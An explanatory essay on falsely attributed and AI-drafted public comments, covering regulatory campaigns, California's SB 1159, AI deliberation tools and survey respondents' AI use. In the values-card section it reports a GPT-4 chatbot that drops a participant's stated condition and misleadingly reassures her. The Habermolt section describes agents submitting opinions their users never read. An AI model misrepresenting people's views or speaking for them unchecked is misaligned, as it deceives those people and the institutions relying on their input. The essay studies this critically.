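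### The South Coast air district

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. Manufacturers would have had sales targets of 30% heat pumps in 2027, rising to 90% in 2036, and would have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. District staff estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

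The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, whereas most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. It rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

Months later, a Los Angeles Times investigation reported that Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick to generate the emails. Klink is also a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid. Government Technology republished the investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

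It is uncertain whether the emails changed the result. People inside the agency told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said in a sponsored trade article that they made "a massive difference in turning the tide", but he had sold the campaign and had every reason to say so. The board was also under other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to take it to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and about 250 people joined the meeting to argue for or against them. The margin was two votes, so any of these could have changed the result.

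#### Did the named people consent?

District staff grew suspicious after reading the emails. One thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. The shared address is weaker evidence than it seems, because a campaign platform can send email for people who have agreed to it.

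Staff then contacted 172 of the named senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent letters and three said they had no knowledge of them. The district rightly concluded that it had too few answers to judge the whole batch. The replies show only that between 3 and 170 of the 172 did not know about their letters, or anywhere from 2% to 99%. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share who did not know would be roughly 15% to 95%, and people who answer a government email about a letter they never sent are probably not a random sample.

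Even three denials are a problem for a board that takes comments at face value, and they are hard to interpret. Someone may have used the three names without asking, or the people may have pressed a button in a campaign email without reading the letter and then forgotten. The letters fail the endorsement test either way, but only the first case would be impersonation.

Klink said CiviClick helped to inform constituents and made it easy for them to contact the board. Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's founder and chief executive, said the company contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. If each email came from a different person, about 4% of those contacted responded. A genuine campaign could get that response rate, and CiviClick's records might show whether this one was genuine.

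#### Did a language model write the emails?

The evidence that AI drafted the emails is even weaker. CiviClick calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform" and sells a tool that helps write custom letters. The Los Angeles Times noted that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI, despite the headline on the republished version. Clevinger has since denied using AI to write these emails, both to the newspaper and to Takemura, but confirmed that clients can use it to personalise messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doesn't believe him. The district analysed the emails' language and metadata and found them suspect, but did not conclude that AI had written them.

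There is direct testimony that some people did not consent, but no public proof that AI wrote any of the emails. Later accounts often merge these two claims. A coalition of California local governments wrote to legislators that a consultant had used AI to generate the emails. It also said that "many" of the people contacted knew nothing about them, when the actual number was three. *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of a bill that responded to the case, quotes this letter without correcting it.

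#### Calls for an investigation and a new law

Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. Takemura reported in March 2026 that no formal investigation had begun. Twenty-two state and local officials also asked for one, in a letter described in a Sierra Club press release that CleanTechnica published as *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. ("Astroturf" means fake grassroots support.)

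Their letter covered a second campaign, run through a platform called Speak4, against similar rules in the San Francisco Bay Area. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who said they had never sent the emails bearing their names. One of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, called his a forgery. Speak4 also advertises its use of AI, but that doesn't show who or what wrote these emails. In *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, Green (2026) reported in October that the oil company had given money to a group fighting the rules, and that regulators had recommended a delay. A month later, the Sierra Club claimed in *A Breath of Fresh Air. Bay Area Residents Win Again* (2026) that its supporters had kept the rules moving forward.

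Senator Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159, became law on 30 September 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no votes against it in the final roll call of either chamber. As introduced, it mainly stated that AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under California's laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking. The Assembly committee found it unclear what this would achieve, since no agency treated them as people anyway. Two amendments did more, and the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) includes both:

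- People may use AI for their own engagement with government, including through assistive technology, if the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a person.
- Nobody may knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a person submitted information to a government agency or otherwise engaged with it.

Together these come close to making endorsement the legal test. The night-shift resident is allowed to have a chatbot write her whole comment. A campaign could apparently also have a model write a comment for each of 20,000 residents, provided each resident really sends it, because each person would still be sending only one email.

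But the second provision applies only to false representation *with AI*. If Clevinger is telling the truth, it would not cover the South Coast emails, even if CiviClick had made up every signature. Faking comments with a spreadsheet and a mail-merge program would not violate the provision, though it may break other laws, such as those on identity theft.

The law lets agencies use detection tools. Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill because they doubted that officials could tell who had used AI without interrogating members of the public. Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias, and checking authorship could take away that protection. Checks on identity and consent raise some of the same privacy problems.

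### Faking consent without AI

The largest known case of false attribution in American rulemaking predates modern language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. The New York Attorney General's report *Fake Comments* (2021) concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

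Fake comments came from both sides of the net neutrality debate. The broadband industry paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. Its contractors hired marketing firms that were supposed to offer people gift cards or sweepstakes entries and ask whether they wanted to send a comment. Nearly all of these firms made up the consent and attached comments to names and addresses they already had. The Attorney General did not find that the broadband companies knew about this, though the people running the campaign ignored several warning signs. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit about 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under computer-generated names. About 1.6 million more comments also used made-up identities, and their source is unknown.

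Language models are better at varying the wording of mass comments, but it was done before them. Jeff Kao, a data scientist, found about 1.3 million comments supporting the repeal of net neutrality rules that all followed one template, with synonyms swapped so that each looked different.

The comments mattered less to the FCC than they would have to a board of elected officials. The FCC's chairman had said that the substance of comments was more important than their number, and the agency repealed the rules in December 2017. Still, the fraud hurt genuine commenters by giving agencies a reason to distrust all mass comments. In the Free Press statement *Pro Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*, campaigners asked agencies not to treat comments from the general public like fraudulent ones.

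*Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that officials in Ohio and elsewhere have received seemingly fake comments against renewable energy and in favour of fossil fuels. Clean-energy and good-government advocates worry that agencies will keep getting comments in the names of people who didn't authorise them or don't exist, and say regulators have done little about it.

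| Case | Did a language model write the text? | Did the named people consent? |
|---|---|---|
| FCC, 2017 | No, the campaigns used templates and simpler software | Nearly 18 million fake comments |
| South Coast, 2025 | Not shown; the vendor sells AI drafting but denies using it here | Three of five people who replied knew nothing of their letters |
| Bay Area, 2025 | Not shown; the vendor advertises AI | At least ten people denied sending theirs |
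| Ohio, 2026 | Not shown | Apparently not, in an unknown number of cases |

In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, showed that a government comment process can accept AI-written comments. He used the language model GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change its Medicaid programme, which pays for poorer people's health care, and submitted them through the federal comment website. They made up just over half of all comments on the plan. People who later tried to tell his comments from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss told the agency what he had done so that it could disregard the comments.

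### How much public comment do language models now draft?

There is no good figure for how common computer-generated comments are in federal rulemaking. Higgins's bill would order the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, to report within two years on how common they are and how much the public uses them to take part.

The nearest evidence concerns complaints about banks and lenders sent to a federal consumer agency. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Weixin Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated that language models had written or substantially altered about 18% of complaint text by late 2024. Their method compares how often words appear in human and AI text. For example, if a word appears in 1% of human complaints, 5% of AI complaints and 1.8% of the latest complaints, the latest complaints would match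 a mixture of 80% human and 20% AI text. The researchers combined many words to estimate the share for the whole collection. The method can't identify which complaints a model wrote or show whether the senders read them.

AI has become much better and more widely used since 2024, so the share is probably higher now. But it may not apply to rulemaking. People complaining about a bank usually have their own experience to describe, while many people comment on rules because a campaign asked them to.

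#### Does drafting help bring in more people?

AI writing tools could help more people comment, because formal writing deters those with little time or schooling. The California committee's analysis also mentions people with disabilities as likely to benefit. Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI-assisted complaints in areas where fewer people had degrees, which is encouraging because new writing tools usually spread first among the better educated. But their data don't show whether the people who used AI would otherwise have stayed silent or written a plainer complaint themselves.

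Objector, a British service, is one example of this help. Hannah and Paul George, who live in Kent, designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing plans to convert a building near their home into a mosque. According to the Guardian's account, which the California committee quotes, the service scans a planning application for possible grounds of objection and ranks each as high, medium or low impact. It then produces objection letters, speeches for the planning committee, and videos to "influence councillors".

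The tool's users approve the letters they send, so the letters are not falsely attributed. But a user may contribute little beyond the wish to stop the building. The model supplies the reasons as well as the words, so someone who dislikes a development because it will spoil the view may send a letter about drainage. These letters are therefore further from meeting the authorship test than the resident's bullet-point comment.

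English planning law gives a neighbour who is upset about losing a view good reason to send a letter about drainage instead. Councils must decide applications on planning grounds, which include flood risk but not normally the loss of a private view. A planning officer can check the drainage claim regardless of who thought of it, so a neighbour who could not have found the problem alone has still added something useful. But the letter is poor evidence of what the neighbour minds about, because fixing the drains would resolve the objection and leave the neighbour just as unhappy.

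## What happens when an AI system states participants' views in a deliberation?

In a deliberation, people discuss an issue and look for a position they can share. The organisers want to find out what the participants themselves think, so it matters who thought of a view, whereas a planning officer can check a claim about drains whoever thought of it. Researchers have still built systems in which a language model puts participants' views into words and people approve the result. In the Habermas Machine, participants write their own opinions and a model writes the group's position. In Moral Graph Elicitation, people answer a chatbot's questions and the chatbot writes down what they value. In Habermolt, an AI agent can write a person's opinion and submit it while that person is doing something else.

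### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the Habermas Machine to act like a mediator who talks to each side privately and then proposes something everyone might accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in a series of experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

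1. Participants had five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model read the opinions and drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicted how each member would rank the drafts. The system combined the predictions and kept the drafts that did best.
4. Participants rated and ranked the remaining statements, and the winner went back to the group.
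5. Participants wrote critiques of the winner, and the model used them to draft revised statements.
6. Participants ranked the revised statements, then chose between the first winner and the new one.

The designers' later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), calls the third step a simulated election and gives 32 drafts as an example. People rank only the top four. As *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out, the system infers people's support for the drafts instead of asking them. With 32 drafts, it would discard 28 based only on this inferred support.

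The voting rule has to work even when some statements are nearly identical. Suppose three of five residents want parking permits, the other two want the overnight ban, and the model drafts three almost identical permit statements. If only first choices counted, the permit vote could split three ways and the ban would win with two votes. The Habermas Machine avoids this with a rule such as the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. Each permit statement then beats the ban by three votes to two.

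#### Did people prefer the AI's statements?

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six (439 people took part) and made one randomly chosen member of each group the mediator. Mediators had some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants chose the AI statement over the human one 56% of the time.

That is at best a modest lead over skilled amateurs, and it applies only to first drafts, because the human mediators had no critique round. The AI statements were also longer, at about 126 words against 105. Length affected people's ratings, but people still agreed more strongly with the AI statements after the researchers controlled for length.

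A preference for one text over another doesn't show that the preferred text is more faithful. Outside raters found the AI statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings didn't differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view. The mediators' bonus also rewarded approval, as did the system's training on rankings and ratings.

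The evidence for the critique round is better. In three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the system that wasn't given them. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher, so the critiques improved the text from their point of view. Tessler and colleagues also report in the 2026 paper that the system gave minority views roughly proportionate weight before the critiques and too much weight afterwards, perhaps because dissenters had more to criticise.

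#### Agreeing with a group statement

Suppose the night-shift resident's group ends up with this statement: "The town may need some limits on street parking, but it should protect people who depend on it." She can honestly agree with it, but it would be a poor summary of her own view because it mentions neither night shifts nor permits. A group statement has to leave out most of what each member thinks, and she knows that when she approves it.

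The experiments asked participants whether they personally agreed with each statement. Agreeing with a statement, like signing a petition, doesn't mean that a participant would have said the same thing. The traffic board could still find out what the resident would have said, because she typed her own opinion at the start and the board can keep it alongside the group statement. The authorship test therefore applies to her typed opinion and the endorsement test to the group statement, and the Habermas Machine does reasonably well on both.

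Values cards and Habermolt's opinions need a stricter standard because each is supposed to represent one person's view. So it is a mistake to leave out that person's main reason or a condition they insist on.

### Values cards

Moral Graph Elicitation is a method for gathering values that AI companies could use to train models. It grew out of an OpenAI programme that gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out forms of public participation. Moats and Ganguly (2025) review the programme in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that ordinary RLHF relies on a small set of paid workers and that outsiders can't easily see which values those workers' choices contain. They wanted values that the public could read and recognise.

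Their definition of a value comes from Charles Taylor's "What Is Human Agency?", which also supports the case for authorship. A value is something people use to choose between options and care about for more than practical reasons. For example, when you pick a restaurant for catching up with an old friend, checking that it is open is a practical matter, but wanting a place where you can have an intimate conversation reflects a value.

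The trial involved 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT, about abortion, a child who won't do homework, or the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January 2021. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asked what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. It then asked for personal stories or people they admired, and wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. People could ask for changes to the card until they were satisfied.

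Participants then read short stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Where a majority said yes, the researchers linked the cards for the two values. The resulting network is the moral graph, and a model trained on it would follow the values that came out as wisest for each situation.

#### What an 89% approval rate can show

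The researchers report that 97% of participants got as far as a card, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value was placed fairly in the graph. People whose first answer sounded like a political slogan felt just as well represented as everyone else. The method also scored higher on survey questions about legitimacy than two trials with Polis, a platform where people vote on short comments.

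So most people saw something they cared about in their card. The survey doesn't show that they would have said it themselves, or that they would have turned down a different card.

The way the researchers handled duplicates gives some reason for doubt. When the model drafted a new card, the system looked for an existing card that seemed to express the same value. If it found one, it showed the participant that card instead. In effect, those participants were approving a text that the model had written after interviewing somebody else. 95% of users said their merged card represented them well. The final graph had 85 values for about 500 people.

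Perhaps people really do share values to that extent, as the designers hoped, or the cards may be general enough to suit almost anyone. In the late 1940s the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality sketch, which each student believed was individual. On average, they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. Asking people whether a card represents them can't distinguish shared values from general wording. It would help to know how many people accept a card picked at random.

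Moats and Ganguly have a related worry, that values become less useful as they become more universal. Republicans and Democrats may agree that the wisdom of elders is important, but it's hard to see how a chatbot should act on that.

#### How an approval lost its condition

Klingefjord and colleagues publish one full interview. The participant first wrote that the girl in the abortion question shouldn't have an abortion, because she would be committing murder. The chatbot asked several questions about the participant's faith, then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", according to which ChatGPT "should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs".

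The participant accepted this as long as the user was a Christian. She explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their own faith would violate hers. The chatbot told her that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users and asked whether she was satisfied with it as it was. She said no, so it asked only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot then thanked her for submitting her value.

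The published card omits her condition and recommends something she had explicitly rejected, which is a serious distortion. The chatbot's assurance was also misleading, since the graph's purpose is to guide a model's answers to other people. The researchers nonetheless treat the conversation as a success because it moved from an ideological answer to a more personal value. A single interview can't show how often such distortions happen, and the researchers may well have picked this one because it was unusually difficult.

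They do warn that GPT-4's biases could sway people through the stories about becoming wiser, but the interviews seem just as open to this influence. In almost every message, the chatbot states what the person seems to value and then asks the next question. In an exchange that Moats and Ganguly quote, a participant writes that the girl needs to know what help and medical support is available. The chatbot's summary keeps the principle that she should choose without pressure from other people's agendas, but leaves out the practical help. The method depends on suggesting content for participants to approve, which English courts forbid lawyers to do to fill gaps in a witness statement.

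### Habermolt

The Habermas Machine and the values interviews both take up people's time. Habermolt, a public website, tries to save that time by having AI agents deliberate for their users. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site works and what happened when people used it. Michiel Bakker, one of the Habermas Machine's designers, also worked on Habermolt. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions.

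An agent first interviews its user and builds a profile from the answers. It can then look through the open deliberations by itself at intervals the user sets, join those where it judges that the profile contains enough information, and write an opinion based on the profile. It also ranks the proposed group statements and may propose one. The user needn't be present or even know that the deliberation exists. Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them on the topic.

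#### Whose opinions are these?

Low and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how alike the opinions within each deliberation were. This method converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, giving higher scores to texts that are more alike. Opinions that agents wrote autonomously averaged 0.745, while those that followed a topic interview were more varied, averaging 0.649. In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 autonomous opinions in one deliberation opened with "Technical safety governance is".

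Longer profiles don't seem to make the agents' opinions much less alike. Nearly all the agents in that deliberation had what the researchers call a substantial profile, but the threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences. Across the site, opinions based on longer profiles were very slightly *more* like the others (a correlation of 0.15). Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, also produced opinions that were about as similar, at 0.747. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflect the language model's own default view of a topic instead of the user's.

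That seems plausible, but the comparison is weak. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, compared with 766 autonomous ones. The figures come from ordinary use of the site, where people chose which topics to be interviewed about and probably picked ones on which they had something particular to say. Similar opinions could also be accurate, because users of a niche website may agree about a lot. The shared opening phrase is good evidence that the wording came from the model, but someone would have to ask the users to find out whether the views did too.

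#### Users rarely check

Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written. Every week the site emails them the recent action by their agent that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent them, and asks them to review it. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, 8 had revised at least one. Users never revised 82% of opinions.

Some of the others may have read their opinions and been happy with them, but it is more likely that most never looked. People also seldom edit AI drafts in experiments. Low and colleagues don't count silence as approval and describe the revision feature as barely used. They recorded 48 review actions by 13 users over 22 days, but a special reminder email had prompted some of those.

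When a user corrects an opinion the agent has written for them, the correction usually updates the profile and so affects what the agent writes later. It doesn't change opinions the agent has already submitted elsewhere. The user has to find and correct each of those, which takes more work the more active the agent is.

Here is how the two tests treat the texts that these systems produce:

| Text | Authorship test | Endorsement test |
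|---|---|---|
| Opinion typed into the Habermas Machine | passes | passes |
| Habermas Machine group statement | fails | passes for members who agree with it |
| Values card | fails | passes if the person accepted it as worded |
| Habermolt opinion after a topic interview | fails | passes if the user read and approved it |
| Habermolt opinion written in the user's absence | fails | fails unless the user approves it later |

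Strictly speaking, an opinion that a Habermolt agent submits and its user never reads is falsely attributed text. The user did set the agent up to speak for them, but agreeing to have a representative is different from agreeing with what the representative says. A member of parliament speaks under their own name, and voters can disown the speech, whereas Habermolt counts the agent's opinion as the user's perspective. Low and colleagues acknowledge that agents could distort a collective decision while making it look as though many people took part, and that the people affected might never notice.

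### Is endorsement a good measure of deliberation?

Critics of the Habermas Machine argue that even sincere, well-informed approval is the wrong measure of deliberation. On most theories, deliberation is valuable because people give each other reasons and have to respond to the reasons they hear. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández counts only four points at which participants act. They write twice and evaluate twice, always alone. They never defend an opinion to anyone who disagrees, and they encounter other people's arguments only as the model presents them.

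Palomo Hernández also objects that the system treats agreement as the necessary outcome. It always produces a winning statement, so a group can't end by concluding that its members' positions are irreconcilable. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, after whom DeepMind named the system, thought that people in a discussion should be open to agreement but did not require them to reach it. *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), a blog post, reports that he told the Süddeutsche Zeitung that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for any future project.

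Other critics are more sympathetic to the technology. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what sort of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether that agreement is morally inclusive. A critique in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, finds the statistics sound but the underlying idea of deliberation too simple. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system doesn't inform participants about the issue, as a citizens' assembly would, and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. In Zaghouani's summary, in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the critics agree that endorsement isn't enough and that participants must also be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them.

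Some of these criticisms go too far. Palomo Hernández describes the designers' idea of fairness as utilitarian, meaning that the system picks the statement with the highest total approval. That fits a version from 2022 better than the current one, which combines rankings as an election would. He also argues that the system takes people's preferences as given, but in the experiments, participants' positions moved closer together after they used it, which didn't happen when people simply read each other's opinions. Critics can still object that people changed their minds because they read a model's statement, not because they argued with each other.

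A more practical problem is that aiming for endorsement may favour vague statements. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement from the same opinions. Two AI models, but no human users, judged how well each result represented the agents and how easily a policymaker could act on it. Habermolt's method came first for representation, but the two judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being actionable. Statements from a language model simply told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The researchers conclude that the two goals conflict, but their judges disagreed about how much. Each method's score for representation was the share of comparisons it won against a plain AI summary. Habermolt's method won 62% and the specific statements 26% according to one judge, but 93% and 87% according to the other.

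The designers' main answer is that people can do more than approve what the system writes. In the Habermas Machine they can criticise a statement and get a new one, and people can also edit values cards and Habermolt opinions. Tessler and colleagues say that the Habermas Machine's cycle of criticism and revision could go on for more rounds than the experiments allowed. They also present the system as one part of a larger process, in which live discussion would happen elsewhere, perhaps with human moderators, and the system would only help a group to put its common ground into words.

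This is a good answer for the Habermas Machine, where everyone is asked to write a critique and an experiment showed that the critiques improved the result. It is much weaker for the other systems. The participant in the published values interview objected clearly and more than once, but the card went in unchanged. Habermolt's users are completely free to correct their agents but hardly ever do. Making them review every opinion before it goes out would fix much of that, but would take up the time Habermolt was designed to save.

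## How do survey researchers treat answers that respondents did not write?

Most answers in an opinion survey are endorsements. A researcher writes the question and the possible answers, and respondents pick the answer closest to what they think. If the town with the parking ban surveyed its residents, the night-shift worker could tick "I oppose the ban but would accept permits" without writing anything, and no pollster would doubt that the answer was hers. Survey researchers apply the authorship test only to open-ended questions, which ask people to write an answer themselves, although language models can now write those answers too.

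### Why ready-made answers are acceptable

Pollsters trust ticked boxes because of how they write and present the options. Everyone sees the same options, so if two people answer differently, the difference probably comes from the people. The wording should be balanced, which for the parking question means mentioning crowded streets as well as residents without driveways. Software often shuffles the options, since people tend to favour whatever comes first on a page. Shuffling spreads that effect evenly across the options, though it doesn't stop people from favouring the first one they see.

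Outsiders can also check the wording, because *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) to publish the exact text of any question whose results they report. The campaign's one-click letter has none of these protections. It offers one position in loaded language, and the traffic board never sees what the group sent to anyone else.

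Even a well-written list affects the answers. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, warns that the choice, number and order of options can influence how people respond. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Of those who heard a list of five issues, 58% picked the economy. Of those who answered in their own words, only 35% named it, and 43% gave an answer that wasn't on the list. Many who picked the economy from the list presumably did care about it but would have thought of something else first, so they weren't necessarily wrong about themselves. To make lists fit people's views better, researchers sometimes ask the question open-ended in a pilot survey and turn the most common answers into options.

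### Agreeing with whatever the question says

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In a review for the *Handbook of Survey Research* (2010), Jon Krosnick and Stanley Presser found that on average 52% of people agreed with a statement, while only 42% disagreed with its opposite.

Suppose the parking survey produced those figures. Half the residents read that the town should ban overnight parking, and 52% of them agree. The other half read that the town should allow it, and 42% of them disagree. If acquiescence is equally strong for both wordings, true support for the ban is halfway between, at 47%. A board that asked only the first question would report majority support for the ban.

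The effect can be much larger for obscure or conspiratorial claims. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts (2023) randomly gave people opposite versions of the same yes-or-no questions and found that acquiescence could raise the apparent number of believers by about half, for example from 20% to 30%.

Some acquiescence may come from people who aren't really answering the questions. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, a reply to Hill and Roberts, reanalysed their data and found an odd link between acquiescence and education. It traced the link to inattentive and fraudulent responses in the original panel. Attention checks alone did not remove all of these responses.

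The usual remedy for acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, is to have people choose between two opposing statements instead of accepting or rejecting one. Researchers don't always use this remedy, and *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* reports that political scientists frequently overlook the problem.

### People without a settled opinion

Some respondents who have no opinion pick an answer anyway. When George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked people in Cincinnati about the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which did not exist, about a third gave an opinion.

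The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers non-attitudes. His paper "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964) used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 65% took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Converse suggested that some people had firm opinions and the rest answered as if tossing a coin. If a share *s* of people have firm opinions, the share who give the same answer twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting that to 65% gives *s* = 30%.

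This model also predicts that people's answers will match their earlier ones as well after four years as after two, because firm opinions don't change and each coin flip is independent of the last. Converse found this pattern on a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business. He concluded that fewer than 20% of people had a real and stable opinion on it.

Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions caused much of the instability. Someone with a steady view of government might still hesitate over a sentence that covers both power stations and housing. John Zaller offered a third explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people hold many considerations, some of them conflicting, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. The night-shift worker may think of her own car if the survey arrives after a shift, or of the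 ambulance that couldn't get down her street if the previous question was about emergency services. Either answer would be sincere, but she wouldn't have had it ready before she was asked.

Confidence is not a reliable sign of a settled opinion. Graham (2023) found in *Measuring Misperceptions?* that even people who said they were 100% certain of a falsehood often changed their answers over time.

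Whoever chooses the words has a lot of influence over people who haven't made up their minds, who may include annotators comparing two AI answers. Pollsters can accept this influence because it is the same for everyone and other researchers can study it by changing the wording. When each person approves a different AI draft, the influence varies from person to person, and researchers can't study it that way.

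### Why open-ended answers have to be the respondent's own

Researchers ask open-ended questions to learn what people think of without prompting and how they word it. If a model supplies the content, the answer shows what the model associates with the question.

Using AI to answer open-ended survey questions was already common in 2024. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed people on Prolific, a platform that recruits participants for paid online studies, and 34% of them said they had used language models at least once to help answer such questions. According to Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, the survey had about 800 participants. About a quarter sometimes used AI for help with writing, and fewer than a tenth used it very often.

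Respondents who used AI most often said they needed help expressing their thoughts. Many also used it when they found the instructions unclear. People who never used it tended to say that it would be cheating or harm the research. Use was higher among men, Black participants, Republicans, college graduates and people new to Prolific, so any distortion from AI could look like a real difference between groups.

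Simone Zhang and colleagues compared human answers from three studies that predated ChatGPT with answers from language models to find out what AI might change. The models' answers were more uniform and more positive, particularly about social groups. According to Zulkey, the human answers were more concrete and emotional, and contained more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. A survey meant to measure prejudice would underestimate it if many respondents used AI.

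But the researchers generated the model text themselves, so the comparison shows what could happen when a model replaces a person's answer, which may be quite different from correcting its grammar. Xu told Zulkey that she worried less about people using AI to sharpen an opinion they already had than about people borrowing a model's description of what others think. The first group would fail the authorship test mainly on wording, and the second on content as well. Researchers who receive only the finished text usually can't tell the two groups apart.

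### How many respondents use AI?

Estimates of how often respondents submit answers they did not write vary widely. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, reports a pilot study on Prolific. On a page with an open-ended question, 45% of participants copied something, pasted something or did both. Many of the answers looked AI-written, and some included phrases such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

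The 45% figure counts copying as well as pasting, so it includes anyone who copied the question into a dictionary and does not show that 45% pasted AI text. The earlier version, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025), described "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions", but the published paper calls the copying and pasting only a sign of potential AI use. In the main study, which blocked pasting and added bot checks, 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste.

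Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used a stricter measure in a survey about drones and privacy. They suspected AI use if someone both copied survey text and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open-ended question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks. When they asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged nobody, but the groups were too small to show that asking made the difference.

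The researchers also asked people whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 chose a scientist or technologist, and six of those named Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 people chose a scientist or technologist. This second group most often named someone close to them, such as a relative who had died.

When a survey asked how drone operators should handle their data, suspected AI answers had a median of 31 words, compared with 12 for the rest, and typically covered four themes instead of one. Only 11% of them asked for the data to be deleted, compared with 30% of the other answers. AI may have distorted the responses, but the differences could also partly reflect who uses MTurk, since 41 of the 46 suspected users came from that platform and its data was poor long before language models.

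### Telling respondents from bots

This section concerns real people who get help with their answers. Bots that pose as respondents are a separate problem. A person who reads an AI answer, agrees with it and pastes it in has endorsed it but has not written it. When an AI agent completes the whole survey and nobody reads the answers, those answers fail both the endorsement and authorship tests.

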